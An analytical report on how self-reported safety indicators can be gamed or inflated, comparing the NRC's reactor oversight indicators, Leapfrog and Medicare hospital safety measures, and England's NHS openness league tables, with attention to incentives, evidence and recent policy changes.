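The indicator for unplanned power changes offers the most obvious opportunity for gaming. It counts changes of more than 20% of full power that begin less than 72 hours after the plant discovers a problem. If operators find a faulty pump at noon on Monday, a power reduction of that size counts if it starts on Thursday morning but not if they wait until that afternoon. A plant close to the indicator's threshold therefore has a reason to wait.

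It remains a prediction that plants would wait out the 72 hours. NRC's account of the indicator records no case of it, although it does record the industry's worry about manual scrams. A delay could also be innocent, since a reduction planned over three days may be safer than a hurried one. Investigators could look for a cluster of reductions just after 72 hours, like the cluster of ambulance response times at eight minutes in England. They would need the time of discovery and the start time for each reduction, but the indicator gives only a total. The question matters because this indicator was one of the two that best matched NRC's earlier judgments of which plants were performing poorly.

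An NRC employee who answered the 2011 survey anonymously accused companies of deliberately delaying their questions about disputed events, so that older events would drop out of the count before a new one entered it. The employee named two plants. For example, a plant with one complicated scram in the spring and a disputed one the following winter would have two in four quarters, and turn white, if the winter event were recorded immediately. If the dispute lasted until the spring event was more than a year old, the count would never rise above one.

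The same employee said that companies adjusted their risk models when an index of safety-system reliability was about to turn white. In its reply, NRC neither confirmed nor refuted these claims. It said it acts when a company delays correcting its data or puts off maintenance to protect an indicator, and it invited people with evidence of wrongdoing to report it. The claims are one insider's testimony, not a documented case, and only 15 people or organizations answered the survey, two of them NRC employees.

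GAO had already found that disputes over indicator data could delay extra inspections, though it did not accuse anyone of causing delays on purpose. Inspectors checked the data only once a year, so a disagreement might not come to light for a year and could take even longer to settle, and the plant kept its better color rating in the meantime.

The NRC anticipated some gaming when it designed its indicators for emergency drills. The main indicator is the share of key tasks, such as notifying the authorities, that staff complete accurately and on time. The NRC realized that a company could rehearse one team several times and send it to every assessed drill. It therefore added a second indicator, the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill in the past two years. A drill counts toward participation only if its results also count toward the success rate, so a company cannot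 raise its participation figure by putting weaker staff through unscored drills.

The designers also noticed that a plant could dilute its failures by holding more drills. If staff fail 6 tasks out of 50, the success rate is 88% and the indicator is white. If they then complete another 20 tasks without a failure in extra drills, the rate rises to 64 out of 70, or 91%, and the indicator turns green. NRC considered capping the number of tasks that count but decided against it because the extra drills give staff more practice, so the easiest way to raise the success rate also improves the performance it is supposed to measure.

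### Why nearly every indicator is green

From 2001 through 2005, plants submitted more than 30,000 indicator reports, and GAO found that only 156 were outside the green range. None was yellow or red. Four of the 15 indicators then in use had never left green at any plant. NRC had set the thresholds so that about 5% of plants would exceed each one, but GAO put the actual figure at less than 1%.

The contrast is weaker than it looks because the 5% came from each plant's worst recorded value, while the 156 are individual quarterly reports, and a plant's worst quarter is worse than its typical one. Of the 103 plants, 57 had at least one indicator outside green during the five years. Still, the indicators gave NRC less early warning than it had hoped, and they have turned white even less often since. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*,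 calculates that the average yearly number of results worse than green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. All the later ones involved sudden disturbances in a plant's operation, so the indicators for drills and radiation, for example, were green everywhere for ten years.

Industry officials attribute the green results to good performance, and independent evidence supports this. NRC analyzes events and equipment failures that could have led to an accident, and King reports that their yearly number fell by about 60% over 25 years. The average number of scrams since 2020 is roughly half what it was in the system's first five years. Too few reactors closed over this period to explain the declines.

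Some of the green results also come from managers aiming at the thresholds. Several plant managers told GAO that they "manage to" the thresholds and often fix a problem well before an indicator crosses one. That may be what NRC wants if the fix makes the plant safer, but it becomes a problem when managers neglect what the indicators don't cover. Benner, Collins and colleagues (2013), in *Reactor Oversight Process Independent Assessment*, record a comment that the system had taught companies to focus only on what it covers, but they give no example.

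Other indicators were green because they measured the wrong thing or measured it poorly. At one plant the indicator for the public warning system had always been green, yet NRC inspectors told GAO that the system did not always work properly. In the 2011 survey, NRC employees called the thresholds too high. The agency replied that it had based them on the industry's performance in 1995–1997 because it wanted to maintain that level of safety, not to push plants to improve. As the industry improves, fewer plants will cross these thresholds.

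### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a pineapple-sized cavity where boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The lid is one of the main barriers that keep radioactive material from escaping. The NRC gave the plant a red inspection finding and assigned a special panel to oversee it.

The indicators had not shown a serious problem. No US plant reported a yellow or red indicator from 2001 through 2005, so none at Davis-Besse could have been worse than white in the year before the discovery. One indicator measures coolant leakage, but only from sources the plant has identified, so an untraced leak would not have raised it.

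According to GAO, an NRC task force later recommended improving how the indicators track unidentified leakage. NRC said it had carried out almost all of the task force's recommendations, but its 2024 document still defines the indicator in terms of identified leakage and lists no significant changes to it.

The older approach had not singled out Davis-Besse either. Before launching the new system, NRC tried the indicators on 17 plants that its senior managers had already rated, and Davis-Besse was one of four rated "average". The indicators generally separated the best plants from the worst but were less good at distinguishing plants in the middle. NRC did not expect them to catch everything and warned that a few serious events may come with little or no sign of decline beforehand.

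### Safety culture without a score

After Davis-Besse, GAO and others pressed NRC to pay more attention to safety culture, which might reveal a plant's decline before its equipment failed. NRC had recognized its importance as early as 1989 but considered maintaining it the companies' job. It was reluctant to assess culture directly because it did not want to get involved in managing plants. Some industry officials also argued that assessing something so hard to measure would bring back the subjectivity the new system was meant to remove.

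NRC therefore has no culture indicator and publishes no culture score. When inspectors find a problem, they consider whether its cause lay in one of three "cross-cutting" areas:

- human performance, such as a failure to follow procedures
- the plant's ability to identify and fix its own problems
- the safety-conscious work environment, meaning whether workers feel free to raise concerns without retaliation

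Under the rules GAO described in 2006, NRC could formally notify a company of a "substantive" issue if more than three findings in a year had similar causes and the agency was concerned about the company's progress. In 2006, NRC also introduced more direct assessments of safety culture at poorly performing plants. The industry also runs its own confidential peer reviews.

This approach is harder to game than a published survey score, because a company cannot raise its result by coaching staff on how to answer. But it reveals very little about whether people speak up. Of 1,890 findings that inspectors linked to a cross-cutting area from 2001 through 2005, only five concerned the work environment. Inspectors can see that a worker skipped a step in a procedure, but they can seldom tell from a faulty valve that workers fear a manager.

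It is also unclear how well the approach predicts trouble. GAO found that every plant that reached the highest level of oversight had an open issue in human performance or problem-solving before or during that time. Part of this link is automatic, because a plant with many findings is more likely both to get extra oversight and to have several findings with the same cause. Benner and colleagues, NRC staff with no recent role in running the system, noted in 2013 that nobody had rigorously compared the safety benefits of this work with its cost. Some of their interviewees thought the substantive issues predicted performance poorly.

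A member of the public who answered the 2011 survey called the lack of culture indicators "glaring". NRC replied that plants submit indicator data up to 21 days after a quarter ends, so causes noted during inspections may give an earlier warning. In 2006, GAO had made a smaller request, asking NRC to publish more of what it already knew. At the time, people had to read each plant's assessment letter to find out which plants had open cross-cutting issues.

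NRC has since made its culture labels less detailed. Inspectors used to choose from 23 labels for the cause of a finding, and they spent time arguing with companies over which one fit. Gavrilas (2025), in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, proposed keeping only the three broad areas to reduce subjectivity and save time. The commissioners agreed in January 2026, as Safford (2026) records in *Staff Requirements*, and told staff to rethink how many findings should signal a wider problem. The number needs rethinking because findings once spread over 23 labels will now fall under three. There is less to argue about with fewer labels, but the public also learns less about what is wrong at a plant. One NRC commissioner supported extensive changes only if the agency kept an adequate way to detect declining performance, and wanted it to keep monitoring the broader areas.

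### Inspection as a check on the indicators

The best argument for the Reactor Oversight Process is that it has always paired the indicators with inspections. In 2005, NRC inspectors spent an average of 77 hours a week at each plant. From 2001 through 2005 they issued 12 yellow or red findings, while the indicators produced none. The public can look up a plant's figures and attend the meetings where the NRC and the industry argue over what counts. A company that disagrees with a count can therefore challenge it openly, and has less excuse for quietly leaving an event out. Benner and colleagues concluded that the system was working well overall.

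NRC says the reliability index has also led companies to make physical improvements to their plants, though the agency agrees with critics that the index is complicated. An industry respondent compared the indicators to a car's "Check Engine" light, which signals when to look under the hood but is no substitute for a mechanic.

In March 2026 NRC's commissioners voted to reduce the inspections that back up the indicators, after Congress and the president had both told the agency to make its oversight more efficient. Together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security, the reductions would cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A typical site with two reactors would go from about 2,000 hours a year to about 1,250, though at least two inspectors will remain based at each site.

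The NRC is eliminating the separate inspection that checked whether plants had reported their indicators correctly. It was among five procedures that King recommended eliminating, and Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the commissioners approved eliminating five. Inspectors will still check the data as part of other work. King argued that these inspections had found very few violations and that correcting the errors had rarely changed a plant's level of oversight. However, errors may have been rare partly because plants expected to be checked.

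The NRC had planned to replace the indicators with a broader set in 2025, but dropped the plan after industry representatives said the agency already had access to the data it needed. It decided to review the existing indicators one by one instead.

Another change gives companies a reason to disclose problems they find. If a company identifies a problem itself and the NRC rates it white, the finding no longer counts in the action matrix, although inspectors still check the repair. Several white results together also no longer move a plant into the third category. Gavrilas noted that no plant had reached that category through accumulated white results since 2015.

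The NRC justified the cut in inspections partly by pointing to the growing number of green indicators, which the plants calculate themselves. Safety probably improved, because scrams and near-accidents fell, but those declines happened while inspectors were checking the indicators separately and spending more time at the plants.

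## US hospitals that report on their own safety culture

US hospitals report on their safety culture to several outside bodies. Some volunteer their staff survey results to a federal database, which publishes them without naming the hospitals. Many describe their safety practices to the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that gives hospitals letter grades. Most now answer yes or no to 25 statements for Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans. Leapfrog and Medicare publish results for named hospitals, but base them on what managers say about their hospital's practices, not on the staff's survey answers.

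### The federal survey database

AHRQ, the agency behind the 40-item culture survey, collects results that hospitals volunteer so that others can compare their own. An early set of results, *Composite-level Comparative Results*, covered about 380 hospitals and more than 100,000 staff. For each topic, it gave the average share of positive answers, the percentiles, and the lowest and highest scores. It showed that only 15% of the answers about teamwork within units were positive at one hospital, but it did not name any of the hospitals.

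The percentiles are useful because a raw percentage is hard to judge. A hospital where 70% of the answers about teamwork were positive would have been at the 10th percentile, while the same score for management's support for safety would have put it at the 50th.

A hospital gains little by gaming a comparison that does not identify it to outsiders, although its managers may still want to impress their own board. But hospitals choose whether to take part, and if those with poor results tend to stay out, the published average will be too high and an ordinary hospital will look worse than it is.

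Staff who answer these surveys are willing to criticize their employers, but hospitals describe their own practices much more favorably. De Bienassis and Klazinga (2022), in *Developing International Benchmarks of Patient Safety Culture in Hospital Care*, combined surveys from the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries, including the United States. Only 41% of health workers believed their mistakes and event reports would not be held against them, and 52% said staff spoke freely about safety problems.

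### What counts toward a Leapfrog grade

Large employers founded Leapfrog in 2000 to push hospitals to become safer. Twice a year it gives most general hospitals a grade from A to F. Hospitals pay Leapfrog a license fee to advertise good grades, and employers can offer better contract terms to hospitals that earn them.

The Leapfrog Group's *Scoring Methodology* (2026) combines up to 22 measures into a grade for each hospital. Half of the grade depends on outcomes such as infections, falls and surgical complications, and half on how the hospital works, including staffing, medication systems and what patients say about communication. Twelve of the measures draw on a voluntary survey that hospitals fill in about themselves.

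Two of those twelve concern safety culture, and each is worth up to 120 points. One covers leadership structures for safety, and the other covers whether the hospital measures its culture, gives staff feedback and acts on the results. Hospitals earn the points for having these practices in place, regardless of how staff answer the survey.

There used to be eight of these "safe practices", including teamwork training and hand hygiene, and together they made up nearly a quarter of the grade for hospitals that reported them. According to the University of Michigan's *Honesty may not be the best policy for hospital safety grades*, hospitals earned the hand hygiene points for having handwashing protocols, regardless of how often anyone washed their hands.

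### Near-perfect scores and patient outcomes

*Dissecting Leapfrog* (Smith, Reichert and Ameling, 2017) tested whether the self-reported scores matched other evidence about the same hospitals. It used 2013 data from 1,089 hospitals that had reported on the eight practices. On seven of the eight, more than half of the hospitals gave themselves a perfect score.

The researchers compared these scores with rates of infection from tubes placed in large veins and from urinary catheters. They also checked whether Medicare had penalized each hospital for too many readmissions or too many conditions that patients acquired during their stay. None of the eight practices predicted either infection rate. Hospitals with higher scores for feedback had 14% lower odds of a penalty for hospital-acquired conditions, but the researchers found no other links.

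The feedback score presumably refers to the practice on measuring culture, which would make it the most relevant of the eight here. But comparing eight practices with four outcomes takes 32 tests, and at the usual 5% standard one or two would show a link by chance, so this link is weak evidence.

An earlier study by Dudley and colleagues compared death rates at 155 hospitals, sorted into four groups by their scores in Leapfrog's 2006 survey (Massachusetts Nurses Association, 2009). From the lowest-scoring group to the highest, the death rates were 1.97%, 2.04%, 1.96% and 2.00%. In response, Leapfrog pointed to the study's limitations and called for more research and continued transparency. The sample was a limitation, since it included only 14% of the hospitals that had reported scores, according to the Society of Hospital Medicine.

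Neither study proves that hospitals exaggerated. Some safe practices may do little for patients even when a hospital follows them, or may prevent harms that the researchers did not count. Any relationship is also hard to detect when most hospitals have nearly the same score. The results do suggest that a patient choosing between two hospitals would have learned very little from this part of the grade.

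### Why candor costs more than perfection gains

Leapfrog scores each hospital by its distance from the national average, and for the culture practices that average is close to the maximum. A practice adds to or subtracts from a hospital's overall score as follows:

contribution = weight × (hospital's score − average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely hospitals' scores are spread. In spring 2026 the leadership practice had a weight of 3.1%, an average of 117.78 and a standard deviation of 6.91. A hospital that reported a perfect 120 gained 0.031 × (120 − 117.78) ÷ 6.91 = 0.01, while one that reported 100 lost eight times as much, 0.031 × 17.78 ÷ 6.91 = 0.08. The table also includes the other culture practice, which had a weight of 3.2%, an average of 117.68 and a standard deviation of 11.66.

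| Points reported for each culture practice | Combined effect on overall score |
|---|---|
| 120 | +0.02 |
| 110 | −0.06 |
| 100 | −0.13 |
| 60 | −0.42 |

Overall scores run from about 1.2 to 3.9, and a hospital needs 3.202 for an A. Suppose a hospital scores 3.30 after claiming full marks for both practices. If it decides that 100 points for each would be more accurate and reports that instead, its score falls to 3.16 and it loses its A, although its care has not changed.

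The penalty grows as more hospitals claim perfect scores, because the standard deviation shrinks. If the standard deviation for the leadership practice were 20 instead of 6.91, the hospital reporting 100 would lose about 0.03 rather than 0.08. So when some hospitals exaggerate, the rest lose more by reporting honestly. Leapfrog's formula offsets this slightly by giving less weight to measures on which hospitals barely differ.

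When a hospital does not report on a practice, Leapfrog drops it and spreads its weight over the other measures in the same half of the grade. Not reporting therefore does not lower the grade of a hospital that is average on those measures. Smith and colleagues estimated the effect in 2013 by assigning different scores to 1,080 hospitals that had not reported. With scores at the 10th percentile, 54% would have dropped by at least one letter grade, and with scores at the 1st percentile, 98% would have.

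With median scores, however, 49% of these hospitals would have gained at least one letter grade, and with the highest scores 54% would have. The difference was small because the typical report was already almost perfect. A hospital did best if it took part and gave itself very high scores, but one with real weaknesses to report was often better off not taking part.

These simulated figures show that hospitals had a motive to claim practices they lacked, but no auditor in this research caught one doing so. The Michigan researchers, whose own medical center took part in the survey, mainly wanted Leapfrog to stop discouraging hospitals from admitting that they needed to improve. They recommended giving more weight to outcome data that hospitals must report publicly.

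Leapfrog has since cut the weight of the safe practices from nearly a quarter of the grade to 6.3%, so exaggerating them now raises a hospital's grade much less. With hospitals' answers about staffing, medication systems and hand hygiene included, about 35% of the grade rests on self-described practices. Leapfrog also removes questions that no longer distinguish between hospitals. Its proposals for 2026 dropped one about following up on patients' concerns because more than 99% of hospitals had answered yes. Leapfrog attributed this to better performance, which may be right, but the figure would be the same if hospitals had learned to answer yes regardless of what they did.

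### Why 447 hospitals had no grade in fall 2026

If hospitals can avoid a bad result by not reporting, those that would do worst have the strongest reason not to report. Leapfrog's attempt to remove this loophole led to a lawsuit.

Leapfrog had long graded hospitals that skipped its survey, using outside data where it could and otherwise the average score of similar hospitals, according to Healthcare Brew. In fall 2024 it began to fill some of the gaps with the lowest score of any participating hospital. Five South Florida hospitals owned by the Tenet chain sued in April 2025. On March 6, 2026, a federal judge ruled that the method unfairly penalized them and wrote that "the only beneficiary of this methodology is the Leapfrog itself," as Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reported.

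The ruling covered only the five hospitals. But the Leapfrog Group's *Frequently Asked Questions About The Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grade* (2026) says that Leapfrog treats the grade as a national program and does not change the rules for individual hospitals, so it stopped grading every hospital that had skipped its two most recent surveys while it appealed and reviewed its method. That left 450 hospitals without a grade in the spring. *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital* (Castro, 2026) puts the fall number at 447, or 16% of the 2,813 hospitals in the calculation. On November 24, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over 'bogus' hospital grades* (LaPointe, 2026) reported that Florida's attorney general was also suing Leapfrog and its chief executive over the failing scores it had given to hospitals that did not take part.

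Low grades have become rare, with only 38 hospitals getting a D or an F in the fall. Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group's latest safety grades have far fewer low scores* links an earlier drop, in the spring, to the removal of hospitals that had not participated. The drop doesn't show that those hospitals were dangerous, because Leapfrog had been giving them the worst available score on some measures, and many would have graded poorly whatever their care was like.

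Hospitals can game both approaches. A harsh penalty for not responding pushes reluctant hospitals to take the survey, where they have a strong incentive to describe themselves favorably. Without a penalty, a hospital that expects a D can skip the survey for two years and have no grade. Under the spring 2026 rules, a hospital that completed the 2024 survey but not the 2025 one also kept its grade, and Leapfrog reused its recent scores for several measures but left out the culture practices. Nobody has shown that hospitals skip the survey to avoid a low grade or a culture score, and some may skip it because it takes several days to prepare.

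### Medicare's 25 statements

CMS took a different approach to silence with the Patient Safety Structural Measure, which penalizes hospitals for failing to answer but not for answering no. The statements fall into five domains of five:

- leadership commitment
- strategy and policy
- safety culture and learning
- accountability and transparency
- patient and family engagement

To say yes to the statement on culture surveys, a hospital must survey staff across all its units every year with a validated questionnaire, or do so every two years with short "pulse" surveys of selected units in between. CMS lets each hospital choose its survey and decide whether the instrument is validated. The pulse surveys don't have to be validated.

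#### All-or-nothing points

A hospital earns the one point for a domain only if it answers yes to all five of the domain's statements. A hospital that truthfully reports 20 of the 25 practices therefore scores zero if it lacks one in each domain, while a hospital with only five practices scores one if they all belong to the same domain.

The rule sensibly prevents a hospital from making up for a missing reporting system with more board discussions, but it also concentrates the reward on the last missing practice. If a hospital has four yeses in a domain, the fifth is worth one point out of five. The hospital then has a strong incentive to adopt the practice, but an equally strong one to answer yes by interpreting the statement loosely. A hospital with only two yeses gains nothing from a third, so it may leave that domain alone.

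Some of the statements are open to interpretation. One is that safety takes up at least 20% of the board's regular agenda and discussion time, which would be 24 minutes of a two-hour meeting. A board that spends 15 minutes on safety could discuss it for longer, or it could also count a nine-minute item on staff injuries. The form explicitly allows workforce safety to count, so including that item might be correct.

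CDC's *Patient Safety Structural Measure Protocol* (2026) gives hospitals more latitude by letting them answer yes if they carried out the practice at any time in the year. A hospital that first posts its safety figures on the wards in December can claim the practice for the whole year. When several hospitals share a Medicare certification number, each must answer separately, and the lowest total applies to all of them. This stops a hospital group from hiding a weak hospital behind a strong one. But a hospital that honestly reports a low score also lowers its partners' scores, and they may press it to reconsider its answers.

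The form could attach greater consequences to other safety measures. To earn every point, a hospital must use safety metrics in reviewing its leaders' performance and pay, and include the goal of "zero preventable harm" in its strategic plan. Like injury bonuses, this could discourage staff from reporting harm, though so far that is only a prediction. The form also requires a confidential reporting system and a policy that distinguishes honest errors from recklessness, which should help if hospitals apply them properly.

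#### What the public can see

The scores due in fall 2026 will show only each hospital's total. *New 'structural' patient safety measure for hospitals*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, reports that CMS said it had no plans to publish the domain scores or the hospitals' answers. A patient who sees 4 out of 5 therefore cannot tell whether the hospital lost the point on safety culture or on patient engagement.

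This secrecy also removes an easy way to check hospitals' answers. Nurses would know whether their hospital shares its culture survey results with staff, and could publicly object to a false claim that it does, but only if they could see the claim. Publishing all 25 answers would give staff, journalists and patients' families something specific to dispute, much as the US nuclear industry and its regulator argue in public over individual reactor shutdowns.

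Supporters of the measure expect it to direct attention to the conditions that prevent harm, whereas infection and fall rates count harm that has already happened. Leapfrog predicted that it would "make a profound difference". The American Hospital Association objected that the measure duplicated or contradicted other rules and that CMS had not tested it enough. The association preferred to measure outcomes, because hospitals could then choose their own methods. Leapfrog's safe practices predicted infections poorly, which gives that argument some support, but the association also represents the hospitals that would have to publish their scores.

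### Inflation or self-selection

High self-reported scores may be inflated, but they may also be accurate. Hospitals with good practices may be the ones that choose to report (self-selection), or most hospitals may have adopted the practices, in which case the scores would be nearly useless for comparing hospitals.

Self-selection was a serious possibility in Leapfrog's early years. *Hospital patient safety grades may misrepresent hospital performance* reports that about 42% of graded hospitals took part in the 2012 survey. The study compared 35 top-ranked hospitals and found that the 18 participants averaged an A and the 17 others a B. When the researchers filled in the missing measures for the 17 with the participants' average scores, the 17 also averaged an A, and eight of them gained one or two letters. Much of the gap may therefore have come from the scoring method. The sample was small,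 the original difference was not statistically significant, and one of the researchers ran a medical center that had not taken part. The researchers concluded that without an analysis of the hospitals that stayed out, nobody could tell whether safer hospitals were more likely to join.

Self-selection explains less of the high scores today, because about 84% of the hospitals in the fall 2026 calculation had taken part in at least one of the two latest surveys. If high scores had mainly reflected self-selection, they should have fallen as more hospitals joined, but in spring 2026 the average on both culture practices was still about 98% of the maximum. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because Leapfrog has changed its questions over the years and hospitals may have improved.

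Researchers could also test self-selection with infection rates and Medicare penalties, which are available whether or not a hospital fills in Leapfrog's survey. If participants did no better than other hospitals, self-selection would be unlikely to explain their high scores. The Medicare measure offers another test because few hospitals can afford to ignore it. If nearly all hospitals claim the culture practices there too, the explanation must be either inflated answers or real adoption.

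Someone has to check hospitals' claims to tell accurate answers from inflated ones. CMS could compare a hospital's answer about culture surveys with what it told Leapfrog, and ask about any contradictions. Auditors could visit a random sample of hospitals and ask for the survey report, the board minutes and an example of a resulting change. They could also ask staff whether they ever saw the results. If managers say they shared the results but most nurses have never heard of them, the hospital has inflated its answer. A yes is accurate if the nurses remember the results and can describe what their unit did about them, even if almost every other hospital can truthfully say yes too.

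## England's league table of openness in hospitals

Leapfrog and Medicare judge a hospital's safety culture by what its managers report. In March 2016 the British government instead ranked English hospitals by name, based largely on what their staff had told a national survey. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Learning from mistakes league* (2016) covered 230 NHS trusts, the public organizations that run hospitals, mental health care and community services. Digital Health reported that Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary, wanted hospitals to acknowledge mistakes rather than hide them.

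### How the ranking worked

Most of the data came from the 2015 NHS staff survey, and the rest came from the National Reporting and Learning System, a database of safety incidents that staff had reported. Almost 300,000 people answered the survey, about a quarter of the permanent workforce, according to MDDUS's *Fewer NHS staff witnessing mistakes* (2016).

The scoring sheet is now an exhibit in a public inquiry into the deaths of mental health patients in Essex, the Lampard Inquiry's *The Learning from Mistakes League supporting data* (2025). It uses four survey results for each trust:

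- the share of staff who felt able to contribute to improvements at work
- how fair and effective staff thought the procedures for reporting errors were
- how confident and secure staff felt about reporting unsafe care
- the share of staff whom colleagues had harassed, bullied or abused in the past year

A trust received a red flag for a poor result on any of these, and could receive a fifth flag based on its incident data. Its category depended largely on how many flags it had.

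| Category | Rule | Trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | No flags, and in the top 20% on each of the first three results | 18 |
| Good | No flags | 102 |
| Significant concerns | One or two flags | 78 |
| Poor reporting culture | Three or more flags | 32 |

The league table ranked trusts within each category by the average of their first three results, each on a five-point scale. At Northumbria Healthcare, 78.86% of staff felt able to contribute to improvements, which converts to 3.94. The trust also scored 3.92 for its procedures and 3.93 for confidence in reporting, and its average of 3.93 put it first.

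The Tavistock and Portman, a mental health trust in London, averaged 4.00, higher than Northumbria. But it had a flag for its incident data, so it came 121st, one place below South Tees Hospitals, which averaged 3.56 and had no flags. For 17 trusts, the incident flag was their only flag and was enough to put them in "significant concerns". The sheet records this flag as a one or a zero but does not give the rule for assigning it. Another 18 trusts, nearly all community services, had no incident result, yet three of them were rated "outstanding".

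The average survey scores of the 102 "good" trusts ranged only from 3.56 to 3.83, so a drop from 3.74 to 3.70 moved a trust down 23 places. About three quarters of the workforce did not answer the survey, so a trust could move that far because different people filled it in.

### What a high incident count means

Incident counts depend on how willing staff are to report as well as on how dangerous a hospital is, so a regulator who rewards low counts also discourages reporting. Rewarding high counts instead gives managers a reason to encourage more reports, and trivial incidents are the easiest to add.

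*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) studied almost 5.9 million reports from English acute hospitals. In 2011 the median hospital had 5.87 reports per 100 admissions, and about 29% of all reports involved harm to a patient. At those rates, a hospital with 50,000 admissions would have about 2,935 reports, some 850 of them involving harm. If staff filed ten more trivial reports a week at their managers' request, the rate would rise to 6.9 per 100 admissions and the share involving harm would fall to 25%. The hospital would look more open and less harmful, although it had injured just as many patients.

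The study did not look for this kind of padding, so it remains a prediction. Padding would also be hard to prove, because some reports that look trivial describe near misses worth knowing about.

The number of reports has depended heavily on people's willingness to file them. Acute hospitals sent in about 67,000 reports in total from 2003 to 2005 and almost 1.1 million in 2013, and they can't have become that much more dangerous in a decade. Most harm may still go unreported. Howell and colleagues cite an earlier review of patients' case notes, which found that the national system had recorded only 5% of the errors that caused harm.

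The researchers expected better hospitals to report more incidents, but they found no significant relationship between reporting rates and either death rates or patients' satisfaction. According to the paper's summary, hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but in its tables that link is well short of statistical significance. Three months before the league table appeared, the researchers published their conclusion that regulators should not use reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety.

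Many patients die however good their care is, so death rates are a crude measure of safety, and reporting rates could still reveal something about it. The survey data suggest that reporting rates partly reflect openness. Hospitals had more reports where staff said their employer encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and fewer where staff said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). Reporting rates had no clear link to whether staff had recently seen an incident. Both correlations are weak, and even the stronger one accounts for only about 7% of the variation between hospitals.

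The government therefore had some reason to rely mainly on the survey. Under its formula, extra reports could at most remove one flag for reporting too little, and could not raise a trust's average. A manager who wanted a higher rank had more to gain from influencing staff's survey answers.

### Criticism and the missing second edition

In *Learning from mistakes*, Pascoe and McIntosh (2016) welcomed the league table as a first step but objected that it measured openness rather than learning. A hospital can record an error and then repeat it. They predicted that reporting would rise without any improvement in learning, and that trusts competing for rank would share fewer lessons. They did not yet have data to test either prediction.

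NHS Providers, the trusts' association, questioned whether ranking trusts added anything to ordinary benchmarking. In *Learning and transparency must remain focus in new healthcare league tables* (2016), its policy director warned against "naming and shaming" and said that readers should also look at inspectors' judgments of safety. The association represents trusts at the bottom of the table as well as the top, so it had an interest in softening the comparison. The chief executive of a patients' charity told BBC News, in *NHS trusts ranked on learning from mistakes*, that hospitals' investigations of serious incidents were often poor and that nothing in Hunt's announcement would fix this.

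Hunt promised to update the league every year in a new report from the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals. But the Department of Health and Social Care lists only the March 2016 edition on its page for the league, so the government probably never repeated it. Without a second edition, no later scores show whether trusts improved, coached their staff or ignored the ranking.

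### How the ranked trusts fared later

Later inquiries suggest that some of the low ratings were justified. The *Learning from mistakes league* ranked Shrewsbury and Telford 214th and East Kent 217th, and rated both as having a "poor reporting culture". In 2022 Donna Ockenden's review of maternity care at Shrewsbury and Telford found that the trust had repeatedly failed to investigate and learn from its mistakes. Bill Kirkup's investigation at East Kent, published the same year, found that up to 45 babies might have survived with better care.

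Some of the better ratings look generous. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, a mental health trust, ranked fourth in the country, and in 2022 investigators reported extensive failings in its care of three young women who had died. The Countess of Chester Hospital was rated "good" in March 2016, when its senior doctors were already worried about deaths in the neonatal unit. The Thirlwall Inquiry later examined how managers had responded to the doctors' warnings about the nurse Lucy Letby. The Lampard Inquiry covers both the South Essex trust, which ranked 20th, and the North Essex trust, which was near the bottom at 218th.

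None of this shows that a highly ranked trust had gamed the survey. A trust can get worse after a good result, and an average across thousands of employees can hide one ward where doctors feel that managers are ignoring them. These are also a few notorious cases out of 230 trusts. A fair test would compare how often serious failings were later found at trusts in each of the four categories.

### The league tables since 2025

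In September 2025 the government began ranking NHS trusts again, this time every quarter and on overall performance. The main measures include waiting times, finances and patient safety. Lawes reported in *Best and worst hospitals revealed in landmark league table* that top performers would get more freedom and investment, while senior managers at persistently low-ranked trusts could lose pay.

Staff answers about raising concerns count toward the ranking. According to the technical notes of NHS England, which runs the health service, they were a scored measure in 2025/26. They remain one for every trust in 2026/27 and are the only scored measure of "safe culture".

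Incident reports get more cautious treatment than in 2016. NHS England tracks the share of safety incidents that cause harm but does not score it, so a trust gains no points by padding or suppressing its reports. The methodology manual for its *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* explains that some safety measures could reflect "a more open reporting culture rather than more unsafe practice".

#### How much the answers count

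Each measure gets a score from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and a trust's overall score is close to a simple average. About 35 measures apply to a typical acute trust and 18 to an ambulance trust, though not all are scored. The answers on raising concerns therefore make up at least 3% of an acute trust's score and 6% of an ambulance trust's.

The overall score puts each trust in one of four segments, and the second segment ends at 2.33. Suppose an acute trust with 35 scored measures averages 2.36, which puts it in the third segment. If its score for raising concerns improves from 3 to 2, its average falls by 1 ÷ 35, or about 0.03, to 2.33, which moves it into the second segment. Most trusts, however, would stay in the same segment after such a change.

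Three other scored measures come from the staff survey. One covers how engaged staff feel, and another whether they would recommend their trust. The third, new in 2026, combines questions on line managers, stress, violence, racism and other working conditions. NHS Employers' *NHS Staff Standards FAQs* (2026) lists the questions it uses. This helps trusts see what to improve, but it also shows managers which answers count towards the score. If the trust in the example improved by a full point on each of the four survey measures, its average would fall by 0.11.

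#### What follows from a bad score

NHS England decides how closely to supervise a trust partly by its segment. Regional officials also rate how capable the trust's leaders are, and a poor score on the new survey measure can lower that rating. When both segment and rating are poor, NHS England is "highly likely" to use its enforcement powers and may restrict senior managers' pay. Trusts that do well on both can get lighter supervision and more control over their capital spending.

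A trust with a financial deficit cannot rise above the third segment, whatever its staff say in the survey. In the first tables, Chelsea and Westminster Hospital had a better average than the trust in eighth place but came 28th because it was in the third segment.

#### Whether staff have come under pressure

Trust leaders have warned of this risk. NHS Providers wrote that pressure and fear of "being named and shamed" could lead to closed cultures and distorted reporting. It was making a prediction about league tables in general, and it gives no example of a manager pressuring staff over their survey answers. Staff may also choose to protect their employer for their own reasons, as some doctors in training do when a survey can threaten their program.

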